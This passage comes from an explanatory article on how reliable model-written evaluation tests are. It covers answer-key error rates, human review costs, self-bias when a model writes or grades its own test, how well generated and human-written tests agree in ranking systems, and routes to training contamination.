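The annotators didn't always agree on validity either. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71, which statisticians usually consider substantial. If about 85% of the ratings were positive, two annotators gave the same verdict on roughly 78% of the questions.

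### How much a 15% fault rate can hide

The earlier example of a faulty key showed that errors can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Similar arithmetic shows how large a lead they can hide. Let v be the share of invalid items, d the stronger model's lead on the valid items, and g its lead on the invalid ones. Then:

```
difference in total scores = (1 - v) × d + v × g
```

If v is 15% and the models do equally well on the invalid items, a real lead of 10 points appears as 8.5. This makes the difference harder to detect, but the order is still right. The order can change if the weaker model does better on the invalid items, so that g is negative. A real lead disappears completely when d equals v / (1 − v) times the weaker model's advantage on those items:

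| Invalid items | Weaker model 10 points better on them | 20 points better | 40 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The last column is an extreme but possible case. The outlying reward model in Land and Bikel's audit agreed with probable labelling errors 40 points more often than its peers. If 15% of a test's items had such errors, that model could tie with one that was really 7 points better. Adding more questions from the same generator wouldn't help, because the share of invalid items would stay the same.

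Most invalid items are probably less harmful than this. If a question is vague but has a correct key, the better model may still be more likely to guess what it means. The table shows how far off the result could be, not how far off it usually is. Even so, a two-point gap between two models on a test with 15% invalid items isn't enough to conclude that one is better.

### The cost of human review, and its errors

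Removing faulty items by hand can cost more than writing the test. For *RealMedQA*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) paid medical students to write questions that a doctor might ask and that a recommendation in the UK's clinical guidelines would answer. They also had GPT-3.5 write questions. Four students then rated 800 human-written and 400 model-written questions, each paired with its recommendation, without knowing where each question came from. A pair was "ideal" if the question was completely plausible and the recommendation completely answered it.

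Only 22% of the students' pairs and 13% of the model's were ideal. The paper's table puts the cost of an ideal pair at $17 if written by a human and $9 if written by the model. Its discussion gives $12 for the model, but $9 agrees with the other figures. Checking a pair cost $1.21 and generating one with the model cost almost nothing, so nearly all of the $9 went to checking, mostly of pairs that the students rejected. These are 2023 prices for an old model. If 85% of the drafts had passed, checking at the same rate would have cost about $1.40 per usable pair.

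Many pairs failed because no doctor would ask the question, so the low percentages aren't error rates for answer keys. The students also often disagreed about whether a recommendation answered a question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.30 for human-written pairs and 0.24 for model-written ones. They agreed much more on plausibility, at 0.64 and 0.60. Kell and colleagues had already revised the instructions after a pilot, so better instructions alone may not resolve the disagreement.

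People make fewer errors on simpler judgments, but they still make some. The three annotators in the climate study only had to decide whether a quotation supported a statement, yet each pair disagreed on 4.0–5.4% of the 1,000 cases, and at least one annotator was wrong in each disagreement. The human error rates mentioned earlier are similar. The first reviewers of Lu and colleagues' education records had an error rate of 5.9%, and wrong annotations spoiled 2.8% of the sampled questions in K2Q.

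These rates are not much lower than the 7.5% of faulty questions and answers that Majurski and Matuszek found in model-written items. A key that one person wrote or checked once could easily be wrong on several percent of questions. The main strength of Chowdhury and colleagues' procedure is therefore that two people answered each question separately. If each person were wrong on 5% of the questions, independently of the other, both would be wrong on only 0.25%. Difficult questions mislead both people more often than that, but comparing two independent answers should still catch most slips. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first doesn't provide the same protection.

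Having two people answer every item in a large test would be expensive, so a builder could use them mainly where the automatic checks disagree, as the auditors of MedCalc did when they sent the most disputed calculations to doctors. People should also answer a random sample of the items that passed every check, because otherwise nobody would notice an error that all the models share. As before, finding no errors in 300 items would suggest a true error rate below 1%. At the students' rate of $1.21 an item, having one person answer that sample would cost about $360, though a lawyer or an engineer would charge much more.

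## Whether a model that writes a test favours itself

The errors that survive these checks may not hurt every model equally. If the model that wrote the answer key also takes the test, it may repeat its own mistakes and get marks for them. A wrong key is only one of the ways a model can benefit, because it can have up to four roles in making and marking a test:

- It may choose the topics. A model that reads dates well but gets lost in cross-references may write mostly about dates.
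- It may word the questions, and its own phrasing may be easier for it to understand.
- It may set the answer key. If it took 30 April for an appeal date when it wrote the Delmar Foods item, it may do so again when it answers.
- It may grade the replies, and it may prefer those that sound like its own.

### Measuring the advantage

A high score on its own test doesn't prove that a model has an advantage, because the test may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

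```
relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models
self-bias      = relative score on its own test
                 - relative score on a human-written test
```

Suppose a model and the reference models all average 60% on a human-written test, so the model's relative score is 1.00. On the model's own test, which is harder, it averages 55% and the reference models average 50%, so its relative score is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, even though its raw score fell.

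Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding from a description of the task, not from source documents. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 percentage points if the reference models average 60%.

The figures for single models are less reliable. Some of the seven had probably seen the human-written tests in training, which raises their scores on those tests and hides their self-bias. The averages don't have this problem, because the same seven models served as the reference group. Their relative scores on the human-written test therefore average exactly 1, whichever of them had seen it.

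### Wording, topics and wrong keys

Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate three of the roles, measuring in each case how far the model's relative score rose. To test wording, they had each model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human answers as the key. To test topics, they kept the model's own questions but had someone else rephrase and answer them. To test wrong keys, they kept the human-written questions but used the model's answers as the key.

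| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All together, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong keys account for about 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the total measured directly, so the parts overlap and the percentages are approximate.

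The "someone else" in the topics experiment was OpenAI's o3-mini, because paying people to rewrite and answer so many questions was impractical. Two of the seven models also come from OpenAI. If o3-mini made the same mistakes as some of the seven, the figure for topics would be too high for those models. The figure for wrong keys doesn't depend on o3-mini in this way, because it compares a model's answers with existing human ones.

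The team also proves that models agree more with their own answers, on average, than with those of a randomly chosen model. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and T the number of models. Then:

```
agreement with own key - agreement with a random model's key
  = 1/(2T²) × sum over all i, j and y of (p_i(y) - p_j(y))²
```

On average, two models agree with their own answer keys at least as often as with each other's. The gap is half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities of giving each answer, so it can't be negative. Suppose model A answers "49 days" 80% of the time and "no appeal" 20% of the time, while model B gives those answers 10% and 90% of the time. Two independent answers from A match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from B match with probability 0.82. An answer from A matches one from B with probability 0.26.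 Average agreement is therefore 0.75 with a model's own key and about 0.51 with a key from either model at random.

The proof applies to the average over all models, so a single erratic model can still agree more with a consistent model than with itself. It also covers both right and wrong answer keys, but only the wrong ones create an unfair advantage, because agreeing with a right key means answering correctly.

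### How a few wrong keys can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 10 of them. The model that wrote the test and a rival model each answer 80 of the other 90 correctly. On the 10 bad questions, the writer repeats its error 8 times, while the rival happens to make the same error only twice.

| | Writer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 sound questions | 80 | 80 |
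| Match the wrong key on the other 10 | 8 | 2 |
| **Score with the faulty key** | **88** | **82** |
| Truly correct on those 10 | 2 | 6 |
| **Score with a corrected key** | **82** | **86** |

In this invented example, the model that wrote the test appears to lead by 6 points but is actually 4 points behind. The example's rate of 10 wrong keys in 100 is realistic for a test written without documents. When o3-mini checked the seven models' keys, it marked an average of 87.7% as correct.

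### When the writer also grades the answers

Some tasks have no single right answer, so a model that writes the test can't gain from a wrong answer key, but it may gain from grading the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, Google and ETH Zurich, 2025, revised 2026) studied this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 short texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations from 1 to 6 without a reference translation. The table shows each model's average rank, where lower is better and tied models share a rank.

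| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. A company that relied on Claude's test would therefore have picked Claude, which came last on the other two tests.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. They also measured writing and grading separately. They used MetricX-QE, a program for scoring translations, as the grader when a model only wrote the texts, and used texts written by people when a model only graded.

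| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The paper concludes that the biases from writing and grading a test compound, and all three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote and graded the test than when they only wrote it. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only graded. The texts were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but grading looks like the larger problem.

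Writing the texts probably helped because the models repeated themselves. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled its other texts, even on different subjects, more than they resembled other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts were partly broken, with the same phrases recurring ten times or more. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation replaced the repetition with "carrying out various other activities". Gemini removed such repetition from its own texts somewhat more often than the other models did. Part of its advantage therefore comes from poor texts, most of which an ordinary human review would have rejected.

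The effect was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, at no more than 0.15 in either direction. English source texts from the three models were about equally varied. The models also wrote and graded open-ended chatbot questions. In English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also gave its rivals better ranks than they got elsewhere, perhaps because it awarded more ties, so its preference for itself was smaller than −0.2 suggests. This source of bias is therefore less of a concern for a law firm with contracts in English than for someone testing translation from Luo.

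### Studies that found little self-bias

Several other projects looked for a similar advantage and found little or none. Zheng compared how well each of eight model families answered computer science questions written by its own family and by the other seven. The GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions, and five other families scored between 0.2 and 1.8 points higher on theirs. Qwen scored 3.1 points lower and Claude 9.1 points lower.

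Unlike the relative scores in *SILENCER*, these gaps don't allow for the difficulty of the questions. On the questions that a program could mark, the panel of models as a whole scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's questions than on other models' questions, and about 3 points lower on Claude's. Qwen therefore did slightly better on its own questions than their difficulty would suggest. Claude still did worse than expected on its own, so writing a question doesn't guarantee an advantage on it. Zheng had also removed questions that a judge model flagged for wrong answer keys or ambiguity, which would take away much of the advantage that *SILENCER* attributes to wrong keys.

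*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes tests in which models look for anomalies in a text. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote one, and none got the top score on its own test. But the method used to make the questions harder probably put the writer at a disadvantage. The same model played both the "teacher" that wrote questions and the "student" that tried to answer them, so the process favoured questions that this model found hard. On the easier first drafts, GPT-4o and Llama did come top of their own tests, but Llama fell to fourth on its test after its questions had been through this process.

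*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that models did no better or worse on questions written by a model from their own family. Those questions probe for social prejudice and have no answer key, so the result fits the view that wrong answer keys cause most self-favouring.

A more direct test of that view lets models write the questions but not the answer key. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) did this with questions about software versions, such as whether version 1.0.5 meets the requirement ">1". (It doesn't under the rules tested, where ">1" means 2.0.0 or later.) A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each proposed 60 questions with answers. Chen and Liu discarded those answers, computed the key with two independent programs, and kept only the questions on which both programs agreed.

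| Model | Correct on its own company's questions | Correct on the other two companies' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% |

Only Gemini's gap is statistically significant, and Gemini did worse on its own company's questions. Chen and Liu correctly conclude that there is no significant self-favouritism, but 60 questions are too few to rule out an advantage of several points, and the other five models did better on their own company's questions. Gemini's questions may have been the hardest for every model, which could explain the whole table without any model having an advantage. Harder questions from Gemini would lower its own score in the first column and the other models' scores in the second.

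### Whether a source document removes the advantage

Neither *SILENCER* nor the translation study used source documents, so neither shows what happens when a model takes its answers from a lease or an inspection notice. We can partly work out the effect from the earlier example, where 10% of the keys were wrong and gave the writer an unfair lead of 6 points. A document should lower the share of wrong keys, because the model can look the answer up. If 2% were wrong and the two models matched the wrong keys as often as before, the lead would be 1.2 points.

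Writing questions from a document doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to repeat the remaining errors in its answer key when it takes the test. That probably depends on whether the models can see the document during the test. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without the misleading sentence about 30 April, so it may well give a different answer. In a RAG test, the system retrieves that sentence, and the model may misread it the same way again. Self-bias from wrong keys could therefore be larger in RAG tests, though this is an inference that no study seems to have checked.

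*RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is the one direct test of the overall advantage on questions from documents. Three models each wrote 500 questions from military manuals, and all three then answered every question using retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 against the stored answer.

| Model answering | GPT-4o-mini's questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash's questions | Qwen3-30B's questions |
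|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.827 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.888 |

Gao and colleagues see minimal evidence of bias, since only Qwen got its best score on its own questions. Comparing a model's scores across tests ignores how easy each test was, but adjusting for this strengthens their conclusion. After we adjust for each model's average score and each test's average difficulty, the advantage on a model's own questions is −0.002 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.001 for Gemini and 0.004 for Qwen. GPT-4o-mini graded everything, but any preference for its own style would have raised its scores on all three tests, not just the one it wrote.

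This is encouraging for anyone who writes tests from documents, but it is a small study of one subject. The questions were easy and came from single passages, and the program had already discarded those that a judge found unanswerable or unsupported. The scoring may also have been too coarse to detect the effect of wrong keys. In a separate analysis, 71% of the replies that lost marks were more detailed than the stored answer, while only about 4% contradicted a fact. The study didn't separate the effects of the key, wording and topic, so it can't show which of these effects the documents reduced.

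### Ways to reduce self-bias

The simplest remedy is not to use a test on the model that wrote it. Xu and colleagues used tests written by their three models to evaluate Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 on Bemba, and the evaluated models ranked in the same order on all three tests. The writer doesn't have to be the strongest model, since Zheng found only a weak link between how well models answer questions and how well they write them. So few models did both that even this link could be due to chance.

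If the writer has to compete, a builder can share the roles among several models. Yuan and colleagues combine four measures:

1. Every generator proposes a list of topics, and each then works from a merged list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer each question, and the writer sees their answers and reasoning before it settles the key.
4. The final test mixes questions from all the generators. A generator contributes more questions if its test scores the models much as the combined test does. The program recalculates these shares until they stop changing.

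The table shows the results for mathematics. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one.

| Method | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Merged topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Shared answering only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| These three together | 0.100 | 0.837 |
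| These three, with tests mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| These three, with tests mixed by calculated shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Mixing the tests accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. Much of this is dilution, since a model that wrote a third of the questions can get only about a third of the advantage. With three generators and equal shares, self-bias was 0.031, close to a third of 0.100. With seven it was 0.008. Using calculated shares made little difference to self-bias, and it carries a risk, because if most of the generators have the same blind spot, the method gives less weight to the one that doesn't.

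If wrong keys cause two thirds of the bias, one might expect shared answering to have helped more than it did. One reason it didn't is that it corrected few wrong keys. The share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. The model that wrote the question still made the final decision, so it could keep a wrong key. Having code compute the answer, or having people answer the disputed questions without seeing the model's key, should work better.

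Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens. Not all of the higher correlation comes from removing self-bias, because a mixed test also has more varied questions and averages out the quirks of each generator. Mixing doesn't help a model that wrote none of the questions, because it is compared with several models that each have a small advantage on part of the test.

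More varied questions also reduce the bias that comes from writing the test, but not the bias that comes from grading it. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 texts out of 200 that least resembled a model's other texts with the 50 most repetitive. With the more varied texts, the bias from writing fell from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude. When Claude both wrote and graded the test, its bias was still −0.60.

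It is therefore worth using a separate judge, or several. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of RAG systems, found that two judge models scored answers from their own model families 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points higher than other judges did, after adjusting for general leniency. Averaging three judges cuts such a preference to about a third, or 0.6 points for the larger one. These effects are small, perhaps because scoring factual answers depends less on a judge's taste than scoring translations does.

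Templates take several decisions away from the model that writes a test. In *SOMA* (2026), a test on videos of people's movements, Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, and rules derive the right and wrong options from existing annotations. Gemini is also one of the models tested, but it has little influence over the topics and none over the answer key. It does help filter the questions, because it and three other models try each one without the video, and the program removes those that Gemini and at least one of the others get right. This could put Gemini at a slight disadvantage, because the filter removes questions it could have guessed but keeps some that a model outside the filter can guess.

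A builder who records which model wrote each question can also check for self-bias after the test, using the scores already collected. The builder compares two contestants on the questions that neither of them wrote. If the rival in the earlier example came out ahead on a third model's questions, the writer's 6-point lead on its own questions would be a reason to check the answer key.

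## Whether generated tests rank systems as human-written tests do

No check described so far removes every wrong answer from a key, so builders who use generated tests rely partly on the argument that a test can rank systems correctly even if their scores are wrong. Most people who run a test want to know which system is better. *STCALIR* (2026), a test of search in Algerian legal texts, uses this argument to defend its partly machine-made labels, which mark the documents relevant to each query. These labels ranked 11 search systems in nearly the same order as human labels did.

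As the earlier examples of faulty keys showed, the argument holds if all systems match the wrong answers equally often, but can fail otherwise. Even if every stored answer is correct, generated questions may be longer than real ones or cover different topics, which can favor one system over another.

A correct ranking is also not always enough. A law firm that needs a system to find 95% of the termination clauses in its contracts has to know what percentage each system finds, which a ranking doesn't show.

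### Rank correlation and accuracy correlation

Researchers usually compare two tests by giving both to the same n systems. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) uses only the order, and accuracy correlation (Pearson's r) uses the scores:

```
rank correlation     = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))

accuracy correlation = sum of (x - mean x)(y - mean y)
                       / sqrt(sum of (x - mean x)² × sum of (y - mean y)²)
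```

Here d is the difference between a system's places on the two tests, and x and y are its scores. The short formula for rank correlation assumes that there are no ties. Both measures run from −1 to 1. In this invented example, five systems take a human-written test and two generated ones:

| System | Human-written test | Generated test 1 | Generated test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 90 | 81 |
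| B | 83 | 50 | 82 |
| C | 82 | 32 | 83 |
| D | 81 | 31 | 84 |
| E | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| **Rank correlation with the human-written test** | | **1.00** | **0.00** |
| **Accuracy correlation with the human-written test** | | **0.41** | **0.99** |

Test 1 ranks the systems in the right order but greatly exaggerates A's lead. Accuracies on Test 2 correlate almost perfectly with those on the human-written test because Test 2 separates E from the rest, yet it reverses the order of the other four. Someone using Test 2 to choose between A and D would pick the wrong one.

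Neither measure detects a uniform shift. If every system scored exactly 20 points lower on the generated test, both correlations would still be 1.

### YourBench's copy of MMLU

The best-known result in favour of generated tests comes from *YourBench*, which used Wikipedia pages to write new multiple-choice questions for seven MMLU subjects, such as astronomy and international law. Eight models answered both the new questions and the original ones, and the paper reports a rank correlation of 1.00 between the two sets of results.

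That figure compares each model's average over all seven subjects. When the developers instead pooled the 56 scores (eight models in seven subjects), the rank correlation was only 0.30. Most of the disagreement is about which subjects are hard. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 91.0% to 52.1% in social science but rose from 56.0% to 65.1% in virology. Such shifts matter little to someone comparing models on the same questions. Within single subjects, the published scores give rank correlations between about 0.81 and 0.98.

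The averages show how much the perfect correlation depends on large differences between the models:

| Model | Original MMLU subjects | YourBench copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

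These are means of the subject scores. On the copy, second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of each other, and the standard error of each average is about 0.9 points, so the order of those three could easily have been different. The paper also prints its own averages, which don't match the subject scores for several models. By those averages, Qwen2.5 7B is second on the copy instead of fourth, which would lower the correlation to 0.93.

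A correlation this high is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but much of it comes from the two weakest models, which came last on both versions of every subject. If the other six had finished in random order, the rank correlation would still have averaged 0.58. The experiment is good evidence that a generated test can distinguish a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters from a 2024 model with 72 billion, but it provides little evidence about whether the test can distinguish two models of similar strength.

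### Twelve question-answering datasets

Majurski and Matuszek made a larger comparison, with 13 models and 12 existing datasets of human-written questions about given passages. They generated new questions from the same passages. With multiple-choice questions from a mix of five generators, the rank correlation between the generated and human-written questions was 0.91 and the accuracy correlation was 0.74. In an earlier version of the paper, which used five datasets, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.79.

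The choice of generator mattered a lot, and so did the type of question:

| Generator | Rank, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | Rank, open-ended | Accuracy, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of five models | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

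The drop in rank correlation from 0.91 to 0.61 for open-ended questions matters because most questions to a RAG system are open-ended. The accuracy correlation hardly changed, so a builder who looked only at that figure would miss the problem. Rank correlation here compares one average per model, while accuracy correlation uses a separate point for each model on each dataset. Part of the accuracy correlation therefore reflects agreement about which datasets are easy.

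Llama-4-Maverick wrote part of the "human-written" tests. It reworded most of the original questions so that they made sense without the passage, and it invented the wrong options for the multiple-choice versions. Majurski and Matuszek were surprised that it was also the best generator of multiple-choice questions, but its success could partly come from having written the wrong options in both the generated and the "human-written" tests. They tried two other models for the rewording and saw little difference when they read the results, but the main figures all use Llama-4-Maverick's version.

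Their textbook-based test is modelled on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and they checked 120 of the generated items by hand. The test avoids this problem because the original questions already had options. The textbooks had no direct connection to those questions. The rank correlation was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation 0.78. These correlations are probably the fairer guide to what a builder can expect from new documents. But nobody knows how well two human-written tests of the same subjects would have agreed, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between 0.83 and 1 comes from the generator.

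### Retrieval settings and answering models

Generated tests may be better for comparing the search settings of RAG systems than for comparing the models that write the answers. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested this on four document collections. Two were public sets based on Wikipedia, and two came from the software company Pega, whose internal assistants had already received real questions. For each collection, the study compared about 100 human-written questions with 100 that GPT-4o generated.

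They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of systems:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order - pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

One experiment kept the answering model the same and compared four search settings. Three returned up to one, five or ten passages, and the fourth always returned ten, however poorly they matched. The generated and human-written questions mostly produced similar rankings of the settings. Average tau was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the stored answer. Average tau was only 0.08 for context precision, which measures whether the useful passages come first, because the top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not enough for a human-written one.

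The other experiment kept the search the same and compared five answering models (four on one of the Pega collections). The two tests' rankings often had little in common, and some were closer to reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes. The generated questions were simpler and more specific than the real ones, so the tasks differed. GPT-4o's style may also have favoured GPT-4o, which was one of the models compared. The rankings disagreed even on measures that ignore the stored answers, so those answers can't be the only cause.

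Both halves of this result are less firm than they look. Four settings form only six pairs, so a single reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. More passages generally gave better scores, which makes the retrieval settings easy to rank. For the models, 100 questions are too few to separate those with similar accuracy. If one model would get 82% right in the long run and another 80%, and their errors are independent, the worse model comes out ahead about 36% of the time on 100 questions and about 5% of the time on 2,000. Two human-written tests with 100 questions each would therefore also rank such models differently quite often. The human answers for the Pega collections were edited replies from the company's own assistants, so they may have carried a model's style too.

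The study deliberately used a simple prompt and no filters, and the models that answered its questions, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, are old. I would treat its negative result as a good reason for caution, not as an estimate of how often a carefully built test goes wrong.

### When the wording of questions decides the winner

Generated questions can also mislead a builder about retrieval. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* compared generated questions with students' own questions to a university assistant and tested three search configurations. Two used dense search, which compares embeddings, and the third was a hybrid that also matched keywords. The table gives the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results.

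| Search configuration | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Hybrid search clearly won on the generated questions, but the three systems were practically tied on the students' questions, with a gap of three questions out of 165 between first and last. A university that relied on the generated test would have chosen a system eight times slower than the fastest one for no benefit. The results probably differed because the generated questions averaged 15.7 words, which gave the keyword search plenty to match, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 words and were sometimes a single word, such as "Timetable?"

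The students' questions were also a poor test of search because a program that ignored them and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored the same 54.5%. The systems may therefore perform differently on the less common questions despite the tie.

This result is compatible with that of van Elburg and colleagues. Their settings mainly changed how much text reached the answering model. More text helps with most questions however they are worded, whereas keyword search depends directly on the wording. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found a related problem. Search systems based on GPT-4 did better than they should have when GPT-4 had written the queries or judged the results, although the overall ranking of systems agreed moderately to highly with human judgments.

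### Closely matched frontier models

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated these document-based comparisons with frontier models of similar strength. Two come close.

In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models write cheap substitutes for two expensive tests of programming and command-line work. Each model wrote one substitute for each test, usually with about 50 tasks, and had up to 16 hours to improve it. The model had access to the original test's results for seven of the ten systems being ranked. The ten systems included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

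The ten substitutes put between 41% and 69% of the pairs of contestants in the right order. The average was 53%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Rank correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.59. One substitute's scores were within 3 points of the expensive test's on average, yet it ordered only 43% of the pairs correctly, much like test 2 in the invented example. Another ordered 70% of the pairs correctly among the seven contestants its author had seen, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new one.

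These substitutes were not based on documents, and replacing hours of programming with short tasks is much harder than writing questions about a lease. With so few tasks, chance also explains some of the errors. The results still show that a strong model can't simply write a test that distinguishes between similar models, even when it has most of the correct ranking in advance.

The other study is nearer to ordinary question answering. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026), a native speaker of Khmer wrote 50 questions and language models wrote the reference answers. A program then scored each reply by its keywords and by how much wording it shared with the references. The same speaker also rated six models' replies to 40 of the questions, without seeing which model had written them. Four of the six were frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two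 were small models.

The program and the speaker ranked the six models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. On single questions, they agreed about which reply was better in 97.4% of pairs with one frontier model and one small model, but in only 59.8% of pairs with two frontier models. This shows that the high overall correlation came mainly from the easy comparisons. The final order of the frontier models may still be right, because a slight advantage on each question can add up over a long test. The correlation also rests on the ratings of one person, who had written the questions.

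The choice of reference answers also affected the ranking. When a model's own answers were among the references, its score rose by up to 0.04 on a scale where the references score about 1 for fluency. Including these answers changed the rankings of eight of the 19 models on the full leaderboard.

Human-written tests share some of this difficulty in ranking systems with similar scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that certain questions in MMLU and other established tests repeatedly favour certain model families. A generator that writes more questions of one kind could therefore decide a near tie even if all its answers were correct. On one of the tests, however, the questions that favoured certain families did not cause an unusual number of ranking reversals.

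### Comparisons that a generated test can support

The evidence supports using a generated test to drop weak models. If a law firm is considering ten models and three score 25 points below the rest on questions about its contracts, the firm can safely reject those three. It can probably also use the test to choose how many passages the search should return, as long as it scores the final answers and not just the order of the passages.

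The firm needs more evidence to choose between search methods. It should first compare the length and other features of the generated questions with a sample of what its lawyers type, and rewrite the prompt if they differ. It should expect even less agreement from tests on invented documents. *SynthDocBench* (2026), which uses generated documents, had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with MMLongBench-Doc, an established test on long documents.

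A generated test alone isn't enough to tell which of two strong models is better when they differ by only a point or two, or whether either meets a fixed standard such as 95%. The firm could have a second model from another company write a separate test and see whether the same candidate wins. If the winner changes, or the lead is small, people should write questions for the two finalists and check the answers. This takes far less work than writing a test for all ten candidates.

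## Whether the questions have already been seen in training

A test can also rank models wrongly because some of them saw its contents in training. Even new questions can ask about facts that the models have already seen. *YourBench* describes its copy of MMLU as "contamination-resistant", but the developers made that copy from Wikipedia pages, which most language models have probably read in training.

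*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score by some route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Tests made from documents usually measure either reading, where the model is given the document in the prompt or through a RAG system's search, or knowledge, where it has to answer without the document from what it learned in training.

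### Four routes to contamination

The contents of a generated test can reach a model in four ways:

- The developer trained the model on the source document. If the city published the Delmar Foods notice, a model may remember the $2,400 fine.
- The generator wrote the question from memory instead of from the document, so other models may know the answer from the same training texts.
- The builder published the finished test, and a developer later trained a model on it.
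- A developer trained the model on other text from the same generator, and some of it resembled the test.

| What happened | Effect on a test of reading | Effect on a test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the source document | It can answer without reading | Usually none, because the test measures what the model has learned |
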